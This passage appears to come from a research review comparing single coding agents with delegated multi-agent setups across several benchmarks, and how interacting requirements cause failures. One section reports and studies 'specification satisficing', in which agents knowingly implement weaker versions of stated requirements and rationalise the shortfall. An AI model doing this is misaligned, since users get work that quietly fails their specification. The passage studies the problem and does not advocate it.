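Separate working copies produced much of the gain. Geng and Neubig tested a version in which all the engineers shared one folder and the manager told them to stay out of each other's files. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this test.

| Benchmark | One agent | Engineers share a folder | Separate working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
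| Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

On Commit0-Lite, half of the gain came from delegation in a shared folder and the other half from giving the engineers separate copies of the folder. On PaperBench, delegation in a shared folder did worse than no delegation. The PaperBench manager starts from a research paper and has to invent the file structure, so it has less basis for assigning the engineers work that doesn't overlap.

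What the manager delegates first also matters. Two CAID runs on minitorch, a small machine-learning library, passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests, while a single agent passed 17.4%. The manager assigned `autodiff.py`, a file that much of the library depends on, only in the better run. In the other run, several engineers worked on code that could not pass its tests without it. These are three runs on one library, but they show that a dependency graph does not guarantee a good order of work.

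The Commit0-Lite score rose when the number of engineer subagents increased from two to four, but fell at eight. On PaperBench, using more than two added cost and time with little improvement. Geng and Neubig attribute these results to conflicts between closely related pieces of work and the manager's difficulty in keeping track of them.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications. Total token use rose with every increase in team size, although tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents. That low average is not a reason to choose eight agents, because it only shows that the total was divided among more agents and does not measure whether the software works.

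Geng and Neubig did not measure the effect of removing CAID's dependency graph or its tests, so the evidence for these parts is weaker than for its separate working copies. They did vary how strictly agents checked the work on eight Commit0 libraries. The pass rate was 60.2% when the manager reviewed each round of code before merging, compared with 55.1% when engineers checked only their own work, as in the main experiment. Manager review also made runs 64% longer.

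### Required delegation on a single task

*Singularity-Bench* tested Codex and Claude Code on building a server for a large language model on four GPUs within 12 hours. Neither agent delegated until the researchers required it. The score is the income the server would earn per GPU-hour at fixed prices. SGLang, a server that human engineers built, scores $8.18.

| Agent | Income, one agent | Income, required subagents | API cost, one agent | API cost, required subagents |
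|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | $9.70 | $2.09 | $42.78 | $69.86 |
| Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | $7.31 | $10.32 | $55.83 | $101.63 |

There were four runs, one for each agent in each condition. Cost rose 1.6-fold for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.8-fold for Opus 5.5, but one agent's score rose and the other's fell.

The two agents divided the work very differently. GPT-6.1 Sol kept the GPUs for itself and asked its 18 subagents for small improvements to the supplied server. When it worked alone, it replaced that server's engine within the first hour. With subagents, it considered a similar rewrite but kept the old design after one subagent warned that the rewrite would not be "a safe flag change". The main agent used about 28% of its tool calls for coordination and completed 8 full-length test runs, compared with 21 when it worked alone.

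Opus 5.5 started six subagents and kept control of the server. It gave each subagent working on GPU code or speed measurements its own GPU with a memory limit, so those subagents could test their ideas on the real hardware before reporting back.

The researchers conclude that how the work was divided determined the outcome. The records of GPT-6.1 Sol's run fit that conclusion well. The evidence from Opus 5.5 is weaker because its single-agent run was unusually poor. That run stopped after 7.2 of its 12 hours and did not use a technique for generating text faster that the better runs had used. In a separate test at lower reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 worked alone for 9.4 hours and built a server that earned $11.07, at an API cost of $90.77. That result was better than the delegated run's and cost less. Some of the apparent benefit of delegation may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

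### Sequential and separable tasks

The largest contrast between types of task comes from outside software. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. In the design closest to flat delegation, an orchestrator assigns work to subagents that do not communicate with each other. All designs had the same limit on total steps, so the agents in a team had to share the number of steps that a single agent could use alone.

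| Benchmark | Task | One agent's score | Relative change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

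In the financial tasks, separate subagents could study news, company filings and effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. PlanCraft tasks have little work to divide. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one subagent to the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only one subagent had useful work to do.

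SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are the two benchmarks that involve code. All four multi-agent designs did worse than a single agent on SWE-bench Verified, by 2.1% to 14.9%. On Terminal-Bench, the best result was a gain of 1.7%, from agents that worked independently. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each benchmark, with eight models. On SWE-bench Verified, the orchestrator completed two or three fewer tasks than the single agent out of 160 attempts, which could easily be chance. On Terminal-Bench, it completed about ten fewer. The code results are compatible with a small loss and show no gain like the one in finance.

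Kim and colleagues class the tasks in SWE-bench Verified as fairly easy to divide, but argue that the small loss there occurs because single agents already do too well for coordination to help. From a statistical model of all six benchmarks, they estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks.

The 45% threshold is imprecise. It is the ratio of two estimated effects, and the numerator, the effect of adding agents, is not distinguishable from zero. The model also explains only a little over a third of the variation in scores in cross-validation. Some results do not fit the threshold. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent scored only 34.4%, but adding an orchestrator still made results worse, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's small number of tools. On both of CAID's benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 45% as a single agent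 and still gained about six points with CAID, although CAID was also allowed more steps.

Yuan and colleagues' explanation, that coding tasks contain few parts with only one link to the rest, accounts for the Terminal-Bench results more easily. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by varying how closely the parts of a coding task depend on each other while keeping the single agent's success rate constant.

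### Why the results differ

CAID's single agent used an average of 84.5 steps on each Commit0-Lite task, while the manager and engineers together used 313. The multi-agent design could therefore do almost four times as much work, an advantage that Kim and colleagues ruled out in their study. Geng and Neubig tried to do the same by doubling the single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200, but its score improved little and sometimes fell. However, some single-agent runs had ended before reaching 100 steps, so raising the limit could not affect them. A better test would make the single agent continue, for example by returning the list of failed tests each time it stops. Extra work is still not the whole explanation, because the engineers who shared a folder used even more steps (336) but scored lower than those with separate copies.

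Isolation explains only part of the gap between CAID and the commercial products. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, 62.9% of Codex's coordination faults were conflicting edits, which separate working copies are meant to prevent. Yet Codex was the only product that solved more tasks with subagents. In one case, a subagent replaced a file that the main agent had already written and built. The main agent noticed, reconciled the two versions and passed the test. An agent that stays active while its subagents work can repair some of the damage, although the repair uses tokens. Separate copies also don't prevent mismatches between pieces of code, such as different data formats, so the tests have to catch them.

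CAID's engineers had unusually good tests for checking their work before merging. Commit0 gives the agents the same unit tests it uses to grade the library, so each engineer could measure its work against the final standard. A bug report rarely comes with such tests. On SWE-bench Verified, Kim and colleagues' worst design joined the agents' answers without comparing them and scored 44.4%, while the design with an orchestrator that reviewed the answers scored 50.6%. The two designs differ in communication as well as checking, but the result fits CAID's higher pass rate when its manager reviewed each round.

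It is unclear whether weaker models, which have more room to improve, gain more from delegation. MiniMax 2.5 fits this pattern on PaperBench, where it scored only 10.5% alone. On Commit0-Lite, however, MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 4.7 started within a point of each other, and MiniMax gained four times as much. Comparing the three products doesn't answer the question either, because each combines its own model with its own way of delegating. Claude Code solved the most tasks alone and lost the most with subagents, which could be due to Opus 5, the staged scripts or both. Running one model in all three harnesses would separate these causes, but the researchers kept each model in its original harness because training may have adapted it to that harness's tools.

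## Several specifications given to one agent or divided among agents

*When Requirements Interact* (Cai, Wang et al., 2026) gave ten coding agents 100 tasks with about ten specifications each, and even the best agent failed 26% of its attempts. Dividing the specifications among parallel agents can make the result much worse. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., 2026) tested only pairs of requirements that compete for the same code. Claude Opus 4.8 met both requirements in 62% of cases when one agent had the pair, but in only 16% when two agents had one each and did not know about each other.

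### Independent and interdependent specifications

Cai and colleagues call specifications additive if an agent can meet them through largely separate decisions. Specifications are interdependent if a choice that satisfies one of them restricts the choices available for another. Suppose a task involves *k* design choices, and *F*ⱼ is the set of options for choice *j* that work when it is considered alone. If the specifications are additive, the set of working designs is

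*F* = *F*₁ × *F*₂ × … × *F*ₖ,

so every combination of individually acceptable options works. If they are interdependent, *F* is smaller than this product, and some combinations fail although each option in them is fine by itself.

In the password-reset example, token expiry and the audit log are nearly additive because a token's lifetime does not affect which code writes the log. The rate limit and the audit log are interdependent because the limiter's position determines which requests reach the logging code.

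Cai and colleagues arrived at this distinction while trying to write difficult tasks. They first added more specifications, but the tasks stayed easy because models could satisfy the requirements one by one. This observation is informal, since they give no figures, but it suggests that adding requirements does not by itself make a task hard.

To build CodeSpecWeave-Bench, the researchers collected requirements from commit histories, issue discussions and pull requests. An agent used these as a guide while it explored a repository and wrote a new task together with its tests. It tied several requirements to the same component or stored data. For example, a task might require the program to validate input, undo failed transactions, and stay compatible with programs that already read the data. Other agents then attempted each task several times, and a review agent compared their solutions with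 the test results.

The tests were often wrong. The review found flaws in 2,267 of 3,067 candidate tasks (74%), and in 1,841 of those, the tests let an incorrect solution pass. A developer who splits a task by specification relies on the same kind of test, so the assumption that each piece has a perfect check is doubtful, especially when the specifications interact. Cai and colleagues repaired or discarded flawed tasks and reviewed the final 100 by hand, which contain 1,044 specifications in total.

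### A task with five linked requirements

One CodeSpecWeave task concerns Skycoin, a cryptocurrency. Each payment carries "coin hours" as well as coins, and the agent has to change how a transaction divides the hours that remain after the fee. The main requirements are:

- Proportion: several recipients share their hours in proportion to the coins they receive.
- Minimum: no recipient gets zero hours if there are enough for everyone to get one.
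- Change: if some coins go back to the sender, the sender keeps half of the hours, plus the odd hour if there is one.
- Order: recipients stay in the order of the request, and the sender's change comes last.
- Compatibility: a payment to a single recipient keeps its existing cap on hours.

Suppose 21 hours remain after the fee, some coins go back to the sender, and three recipients get 97, 2 and 1 coins. The sender keeps 11 hours and the recipients share 10. Their exact shares are 9.7, 0.2 and 0.1 hours, which round to 10, 0 and 0. This division follows the proportion rule but breaks the minimum rule. A division of 8, 1 and 1 respects the minimum and stays as close to the proportions as possible. The compatibility rule can also cause an error, because an agent that applies the old cap to every payment breaks the new proportion rule.

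An agent given only the proportion rule would write code that returns 10, 0, 0 and pass its own test. The agent responsible for the minimum would then have to change that code, and could easily break the proportions or the total if it hadn't been given those requirements.

### Whether the number of specifications matters

Pass rates on CodeSpecWeave-Bench ranged from 44% to 74%, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. An attempt passes only if it meets every specification in the task, so meeting nine of ten counts as a failure. If the specifications were independent, a 74% pass rate would correspond to about 97% for each one, but this is only a rough guide because they are interdependent by design.

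Cai and colleagues describe two patterns among the failures. In one, the agent implements a specification incompletely. In an example that involves only one requirement, Claude Opus 5 had to make the chat program SimpleX recognise web addresses next to punctuation. The agent's code recognised an address in parentheses, but not when a word came directly before the opening parenthesis.

In the other pattern, meeting one requirement breaks another. Qwen3.8-Max repaired how Hyperledger Iroha, a blockchain platform, handles transactions that need several signatures. The code had to add new signatures to a pending transaction without changing other copies of the stored data. All 39 tests passed when the agent ran them. However, copying the whole store left the original and the copy pointing to the same transaction, so a signature added to the copy also appeared in the original.

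The researchers do not report how common each pattern is, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of the 26% to 56% failure rate comes from interactions. It also doesn't establish whether success falls with the number of specifications. Tasks with more specifications differ in other ways, such as the repository and the difficulty of the code, and the researchers kept only candidate tasks that agents sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This removed very easy and very hard tasks, which could hide a trend.

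Cai and colleagues grouped the tasks by number of specifications when they measured the effect of training. After reinforcement learning on 4,670 similar tasks, the model MiMo-V2.6-Flash-SFT improved from 59.0% to 70.7% overall. The gains were similar for short and long lists of specifications, ranging from 10.2 to 12.5 points across the groups. An experiment could isolate the effect of the number of specifications by adding independent ones to the same task, and the effect of interactions by keeping the number fixed and varying how closely the specifications are linked.

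### Specification satisficing

An agent can also fail to meet a specification it has read and understood. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes cases where an agent considers an implementation that meets a requirement but then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. The paper calls this specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough.

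The main example comes from cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. The task was to add a method that uses new data to repair fields that failed to convert, "while preserving structured fields", meaning the fields that had already converted. DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which was correct. It rejected this approach because a failed field missing from the new data would lose its original error message. The task did not require keeping that message, but to keep it, the agent merged the new data with the whole original input, which could overwrite the fields it was supposed to preserve. In its reasoning, the agent called this choice "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests, so the whole task failed.

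Wang and Zhang looked for such choices in 113 long coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. Before an agent wrote any code, they asked it which requirements it had concluded it could handle differently than the task stated. GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one case of satisficing in 61 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. The table counts the reported choices by the agent's reason.

| Reason | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
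|---|---|---|
| The requirement can be read another way | 36 | 77 |
| Some situations it covers will not arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |

These figures count choices that the agents reported when describing their plans, sometimes while still undecided. Nobody checked each choice against the final code, so the figures don't measure how many requirements were broken. But they suggest that interactions between requirements are a minor cause of satisficing, since a perceived conflict with another requirement accounts for only 14% of the choices reported by GPT-5.6-Luna and 10% of those reported by DeepSeek. Most of the other reasons could arise with a single specification, so giving each agent only one would not remove them.

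Wang and Zhang grouped tasks by the number of choices an agent reported, not the number of specifications it was given, so they did not test whether longer lists of specifications lead to more satisficing. Without any intervention, DeepSeek solved 54% of the tasks where it later reported one such choice, 47% of those with two and 54% of those with three or more.

### Asking agents to report their compromises

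The wording of the question had a large effect on the results. Wang and Zhang's method, SATISFIX, presents the question as a message from the task's maintainers, who might revise the description and want advice. The agent can then report a choice without treating it as a mistake. Next, SATISFIX tells the agent that the maintainers did not send the message and that the requirements are unchanged. The agent lists alternatives to each reported choice and checks them against the task description before writing the code.

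SATISFIX raised GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate on DeepSWE from 44.3% to 50.2%, averaged over four runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B gained 3.8 and 5.5 points. GPT-5.6-Luna improved mainly on the tasks where it had reported satisficing, from 47.1% to 55.7%. On the rest, it rose from 40.9% to 42.3%. One would expect this if the method works by making the agent reconsider its compromises.

The advisor role seems to matter most. When the researchers removed it and asked the same question directly, the success rate was 43.4%, the same as without any intervention. With the role, it was 49.6%, a difference of seven tasks. Each figure comes from one run. SATISFIX also appeared to lower the success rate when there was a lot to reconsider. On the 36 tasks where DeepSeek reported three or more choices, it solved 44% with SATISFIX and 54% without.

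DeCRIM, an earlier method, divides the task description into a list of requirements and asks the model to check its work against each one. It did not improve GPT-5.6-Luna's score, which was 44.3% with and without it. An agent that has already judged a choice acceptable may do so again when it checks the relevant requirement. The splitting rule therefore needs to base each specification's separate check on something other than the agent's own judgment, such as a test.

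### Two requirements for one agent or two

Mediratta and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between giving several requirements to one agent and dividing them among agents. They were thinking of large companies, where two programmers may each give an agent a separate request for the same codebase. Their benchmark, ParallACT, contains 155 pairs of requirements. The first in each pair comes from an existing benchmark, and the researchers or GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the second.

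Of these, 85 pairs are called "contradictory", although one solution can satisfy both requirements. They are difficult because they call for different changes to the same code. In one pair, both requirements change a function in Ansible, an automation tool, that checks whether a name is valid. One requirement is for stricter rules that reject accented letters and reserved words, and the other is for an option to accept names with dots, such as `foo.bar`. Two agents worked separately. One rewrote the function without the option, and the other added the option to the old function. Each version passed its own tests, but no automatic merge of the two worked. A programmer could easily combine them by keeping the new option and applying the stricter rules to each part of the name.

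The other 70 pairs are "complementary", meaning that the two requirements concern different parts of the work that have to fit together. For example, a security scanner needs one change to recognise a type of network switch and another to choose the right software names for the recognised device, and it produces the right output only with both.

Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the 155 pairs, and three open-weight models, each run in both Claude Code and Codex, attempted all of them. When two agents worked in parallel, the researchers tried three ways to merge their changes and counted a success if any merged version passed all the tests. The table gives the share of pairs where the final code met both requirements. The open-weight figures are averages over the six combinations of model and harness.

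| Arrangement | Contradictory, Opus 4.8 | Contradictory, open-weight | Complementary, Opus 4.8 | Complementary, open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent has both requirements | 62% | 60% | 86% | 72% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 19% | 57% | 53% |
| Two agents, aware but unable to communicate | 26% | 19% | 60% | 58% |
| Two agents with free messaging | 20% | 24% | 63% | 66% |
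| Two agents told to exchange messages at set points | 22% | 27% | 71% | 64% |
| Two agents with messaging and each other's requirement | 56% | 48% | 83% | 71% |

Dividing the work hurt performance most on contradictory pairs, but it also hurt performance on complementary pairs. These percentages do not predict how often an ordinary split would fail, because Mediratta and colleagues selected pairs that need coordination. They discarded any contradictory pair whose separate reference solutions could be merged mechanically. They also defined a non-interacting type, such as changing a version number and setting a cache limit in another module, but did not test it. Parallel agents might match or outperform a single agent on such requirements.

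The results for individual requirements show why the division fails. The next table covers contradictory pairs. For the two agents, the first two columns show how often each agent's change passed its own tests before the merge.

| Arrangement | First requirement | Second requirement | Both in the final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, one agent | 78% | 76% | 62% |
| Opus 4.8, two unaware agents | 68% | 92% | 16% |
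| Open-weight average, one agent | 73% | 75% | 60% |
| Open-weight average, two unaware agents | 77% | 86% | 19% |

Working on only one requirement made an agent more likely to meet it in three of the four comparisons, by up to 16 points. This is some evidence that a narrow brief helps an agent concentrate, although a single agent's code also has to accommodate the other requirement. The benefit disappeared when the two agents' changes were combined. If the merge had broken nothing and the agents' results were independent, two Opus 4.8 agents would have met both requirements about 63% of the time, almost exactly the single agent's rate.

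### Separate tests and hidden conflicts

Mediratta and colleagues also let agents run the tests used to judge the final result. With tests for both requirements, a single Opus 4.8 agent succeeded on 98% of contradictory pairs and all complementary pairs. Open-weight models averaged 96% and 97%, respectively. These results support the idea that separate tests can give a single agent most of the benefit of splitting the task. The figures are a best case, since developers rarely have a complete set of tests before the work starts.

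Two parallel agents benefited much less. Each agent had the tests for its own requirement, and the Opus 4.8 agents passed them 98% of the time. Their combined code met both requirements for only 38% of contradictory pairs, compared with an average of 32% for open-weight models. These failures occurred even though every piece had the precise check that "contract-first decomposition" requires.

Single agents and parallel agents usually failed for different reasons. The researchers found that 92% of the single agent's failures with Opus 4.8 came from code that did not meet a requirement. For parallel agents on contradictory pairs, both changes passed their own tests in 58% of failures, and nearly all of those produced a merge conflict. But a clean merge is weak evidence that two changes work together. On complementary pairs, 53% of failures merged without conflict but didn't work, because the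 agents had chosen different names, function arguments or data formats.

The loss is smaller when the delegating agent has both requirements. In another condition, which used flat delegation, an orchestrator read both requirements, gave one to each of two subagents and wrote no code itself. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 58% of contradictory pairs and 77% of complementary ones, compared with 62% and 86% when it worked alone. Neither difference is statistically significant. The open-weight models' average success rate fell from 60% to 46% on contradictory pairs and from 72% to 59% on complementary ones.

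An orchestrator can tell each subagent about the other's work, which would explain why it does much better than two unaware agents. It could also run the subagents one after the other, so that the second could build on the first one's code. Mediratta and colleagues do not separate these two effects. Using one subagent per requirement did not beat using a single agent on average in any comparison.

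### Why communication recovers only part of the loss

Letting agents exchange messages improved the open-weight models' results by 5 to 8 points over awareness alone. Opus 4.8 showed no statistically significant gain. In its ordinary messaging runs, 88% of conversations about contradictory pairs addressed the code that both agents needed to change, and 59% reached a concrete agreement.

The messages often came too late to help. Agents never read about a third of them, and read only 21% to 23% before their first edit, because they checked for messages mainly at the beginning and end of their work. Even when the agents made a concrete agreement, 61% of runs on contradictory pairs ended in a merge conflict, for example because both agents edited the same function to carry out the same plan.

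Giving each agent the other's requirement had a much larger effect. Opus 4.8's success rate rose to 56% on contradictory pairs and 83% on complementary ones, neither significantly below the single agent's. In 85% of the conversations about contradictory pairs, the agents now agreed on who would change the disputed code. Runs with such an agreement succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. These agents were also told that both requirements had to hold after the merge, so the improvement may not come only from seeing the second requirement. In 15% of the runs, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew, which in effect undid the split.

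### CooperBench

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, made a similar comparison with agents that knew they were working as a team. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task is to add two features that the codebase can support together, though in 77% of tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflict. Either one agent implements both features, or two agents implement one each in separate working copies and can send each other messages at any time. The merged code has to pass the tests for both features.

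Two agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent with the same model. Across five models, Khatua and colleagues found an average drop of 30%. The gap was largest on medium-difficulty tasks. All five models date from 2025, but ParallACT found the same kind of loss with newer ones.

Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts in CooperBench but had no significant effect on success. Khatua and colleagues explain this by separating agreement on where to edit from agreement on what to build. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for those that didn't, and naming exact files and lines also helped. But in one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines without ever discussing which parameter values their code should use, and the result failed.

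A smaller CooperBench test used 46 tasks and teams of two, three and four agents. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Each agent in CooperBench has its own feature, so larger teams probably also had more features to combine, which would lower success somewhat even without interference between agents. If each feature had the same independent chance of success as in the two-agent teams, success would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The observed rates are lower, which suggests that coordination became harder, but the test doesn't separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of adding features.

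### The rate limit and the audit log

CooperBench and ParallACT both attribute these losses to constraints that link two specifications but may not appear in either one. In the password reset, one specification limits requests to five an hour and the other requires a log entry even for refused requests, but neither gives the order in which the limiter and the logging code run.

Suppose the rate-limit subagent can put its check either before the reset code or inside it, after the opening lines. The audit-log subagent can write its entries either at the start of the reset code or in an outer layer that receives every request before the limiter does. A user then makes a sixth request within an hour.

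| Position of the limiter | Position of the logging code | Does the refused request leave an entry? |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the reset code | Start of the reset code | No |
| In front of the reset code | Outer layer | Yes |
| Inside the reset code | Start of the reset code | Yes |
| Inside the reset code | Outer layer | Yes |

Only one combination fails, but two separate agents could easily choose it. It is sensible to put the limiter at the front, because refusing a request early saves work, and to log resets at the start of the reset code. The two changes may be in different files and merge without a conflict.

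Each subagent's tests can also pass. The rate-limit subagent confirms that the site refuses the sixth request. The audit-log subagent has to log refused requests, but its working copy has no limiter. It might test a request that the reset code itself refuses, such as one for a nonexistent account, and find the entry in the log. A single agent that had just written the limiter would be more likely to test the log with a rate-limited request, because the limiter would be in its context and working copy.

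The main agent can keep the split and still prevent the fault by giving both subagents both specifications and adding the missing rule that the site writes the log entry before the limiter can refuse the request. It also needs a test on the merged code that sends six requests and expects five emails, one refusal and six log entries. But the main agent has to notice the link between the specifications before it writes the briefs, which may require reading much of the code it meant to delegate. If it can't rule out such a link, giving both specifications to one subagent is safer. Token expiry is easier to separate from the log, because any sensible way to make a token expire after 30 minutes works wherever the logging code is placed.

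## Working through specifications one at a time

Giving an agent its requirements in stages can produce better code than giving it the whole list at once. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 61 tasks with 12 models. The models solved 40.3% of the tasks when they received every requirement at the start, and 51.6% when the same requirements arrived one stage at a time. Working in sequence also avoids the merge conflicts of parallel agents, because each step starts from the previous step's code, though a later step may damage that code.

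### The same requirements at once and in stages

FeatureLoop, a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, has 61 tasks from 34 repositories. Each task has two to eight stages, and 33 have only two. One of the longer tasks extends Excalidraw, a drawing program, in six stages. The user first asks for a "Grow" menu on a selected shape. The next three stages make the menu create a second shape joined to the first by an arrow, keep the arrow attached when either shape moves, and let people convert a shape without losing its text or arrows. The last two add blur effects and clipping.

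At each stage, the code must also pass the tests from all earlier stages. The tests are grouped by related behaviours, and the average number of groups the code has to pass rises from 1.15 at the first stage to 4.11 at the last.

Each model attempted each task once in each of three conditions, always in Claude Code:

- All at once: the opening request contains every requirement, and the agent has one session to meet them.
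- In stages: the agent receives the next request after it has responded to the previous one. It keeps both the code and the conversation, but doesn't hear whether its earlier work passed the tests.
- In stages with failure reports: after a failed test, the agent receives a description of up to two problems as a user would see them. It has two chances to fix them before the next stage begins.

A task counts as solved if the final code passes the tests for every stage and the repository's original tests. The table gives the share of tasks solved, then the average number of tokens per run, in millions.

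| Model | All at once | In stages | In stages with failure reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% (1.55) | 68.9% (8.22) | 72.1% (8.88) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7% (11.47) | 57.4% (14.18) | 70.5% (21.40) |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% (1.93) | 37.7% (2.29) | 63.9% (3.82) |
| Hy3 | 21.3% (4.77) | 32.8% (7.23) | 36.1% (11.97) |
| All 12 models | 40.3% (6.91) | 51.6% (12.09) | 64.1% (17.80) |

Every model did better working in stages than handling all the requirements at once, by an average of 11.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.1 to 18.6).

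Some of the gain may come from extra work, since staged runs used 75% more tokens on average. But the size of the gain doesn't closely match the increase in tokens. GPT-6 Astra gained 9.8 points and used more than five times as many tokens. Grok 4.6 gained the same amount with 19% more tokens, and DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 19.7 points with 24% more. A fairer comparison would be to tell the all-at-once agent to go back over its work once for each new request the staged agent receives.

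The staged agents also received their requirements already ordered by dependency, so no stage needed anything that a later stage would build. A developer with a plain list of requirements would not have that help. Some requirements were also easy to separate. Of the 147 groups of requirements that arrived after the first stage, 32 had little in common with the preceding request except the repository or product. One task, for example, combines a check on web-server modules with a function that formats durations.

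### Damage and repair between stages

Agents completed the first stage on their first attempt in 75.3% of runs. At later stages, the newly requested behaviour worked after the first response in 70.3% of cases, and everything requested so far worked in 61.4%. Feng and colleagues don't give a separate success rate for each later stage.

*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) tests 13 agents on longer sequences, with 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each. By round 5, the pass rate was less than half the round 1 rate. For the multi-round score, a run ends at the first failed round. If the pass rates count these ended runs as failures, a steady 84% chance of passing each later round would be enough to produce this drop, so agents may not have been getting worse from round to round.

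In the same benchmark, agents also did single rounds that started from a correct reference version of the code. Most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher in these rounds than when they continued from their own work. Single rounds also keep failures from compounding, so this gap is probably larger than the benefit of starting from correct code.

FeatureLoop measures damage to earlier work more directly. In the condition with failure reports, the benchmark rechecked a requirement that had already passed its tests in 642 cases, and in 73 of them (11.4%) the requirement failed a later check. Results varied widely by model, with later failures in none of GPT-6 Astra's 57 cases and 13 of Grok 4.6's 46.

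Broken earlier behaviour was nevertheless the main cause of only 13 of the 263 failed runs. The two figures are compatible because Feng and colleagues attributed each failure to the earliest mistake that explained it. If a run had already gone wrong for another reason, a later regression (the loss of behaviour that used to work) didn't count as the main cause.

Grok 4.6's work on NextChat, a chat application, shows what can happen when an agent builds on broken code. It repaired the first stage after a failure report, then introduced a runtime error in the second. It kept adding features through the other four stages without fixing the error, and the final code met one of six requirements. The benchmark moves to the next stage after two attempted repairs, whether or not they worked, but a developer could stop if the repairs failed.

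The agents repaired only 113 of the 733 stages that failed after the first response (15.4%), 95 at the first attempt and 18 at the second. Of 91 successful repairs to a single reported requirement, 19 left another requirement unmet.

The 15.4% recovery rate is far below the 95% assumed in the retry calculation for ten specifications. At 15.4%, retries would raise the chance of meeting all ten only from 60% to about 65%. Stages that fail are likely to be the hard ones, so an agent may recover from a simple slip more often. The agents also tried to repair their work in the same conversation in which they had made the mistake.

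Failure reports were still associated with a further gain of 12.4 points in tasks solved. Among pairs of runs by the same model on the same task, 119 succeeded only when reports were available, and 28 succeeded only when they were not. In 57 of those 119 pairs, the successful run never received a report because it never needed one. Single runs therefore vary a lot by chance, and the average over 12 models is more reliable than the difference for any one of them.

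### A fresh agent for each step

Fei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CodeDelegator*, remove the old conversation from each new step. Their system has a main agent that plans but writes no code, and a new subagent for each subtask. The subagents do not delegate further, so the depth is 1. The work proceeds as follows:

1. The main agent divides the task into a sequence of subtasks, each with an outcome it can assess.
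2. It writes a specification for the next subtask. This contains an instruction, the data the subagent may use, and the names, types and conditions of the results it must return.
3. A new subagent writes code, runs it and corrects errors, for up to 20 rounds.
4. The subagent returns its results with a short summary or, if it failed, a diagnosis. The system discards everything else the subagent did.
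5. The main agent accepts the results and moves on, retries with a new subagent and a clearer specification, or revises the plan.

In one example, the second subtask is to clean a table of prices by removing duplicate products, filling in missing prices and converting all prices to US dollars. Every row in the returned table must have a price and a product number. The subagent receives a table with 847 rows and returns one with 821, along with a one-sentence summary.

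The main agent can confirm that no price is missing, but that check would not reveal whether the subagent had used the wrong exchange rate. The next subagent takes the accepted table as correct, so a sequence of subtasks is only as reliable as these checks.

Fei and colleagues compared CodeDelegator with two kinds of single agent. ReAct calls one tool at a time, and CodeAct writes and runs Python. They tested the agents on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline from τ²-bench, and on 127 MCPMark tasks involving services such as GitHub, Notion and a PostgreSQL database.

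| Benchmark | Model | ReAct | CodeAct | CodeDelegator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, shop | DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.6% | 70.2% | 82.0% |
| τ²-bench, shop | GPT-5 | 78.7% | 75.0% | 80.9% |
| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.5% | 59.0% | 63.5% |
| τ²-bench, airline | GPT-5 | 57.0% | 56.5% | 62.0% |
| MCPMark | DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.8% | 26.4% | 38.4% |

CodeDelegator had the best average score on every benchmark, although ReAct did better on MCPMark's database tasks (52.4% against 41.7%). None of these benchmarks involves changing a codebase to meet several specifications, so the results may not apply to software work.

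### Splitting the task and clearing the context

CodeDelegator combines splitting with a clean context. Fei and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured how much its MCPMark score dropped, which gives a rough idea of what each contributes. The middle rows below show the full score minus each drop.

| System | MCPMark score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent (CodeAct) | 26.4% | |
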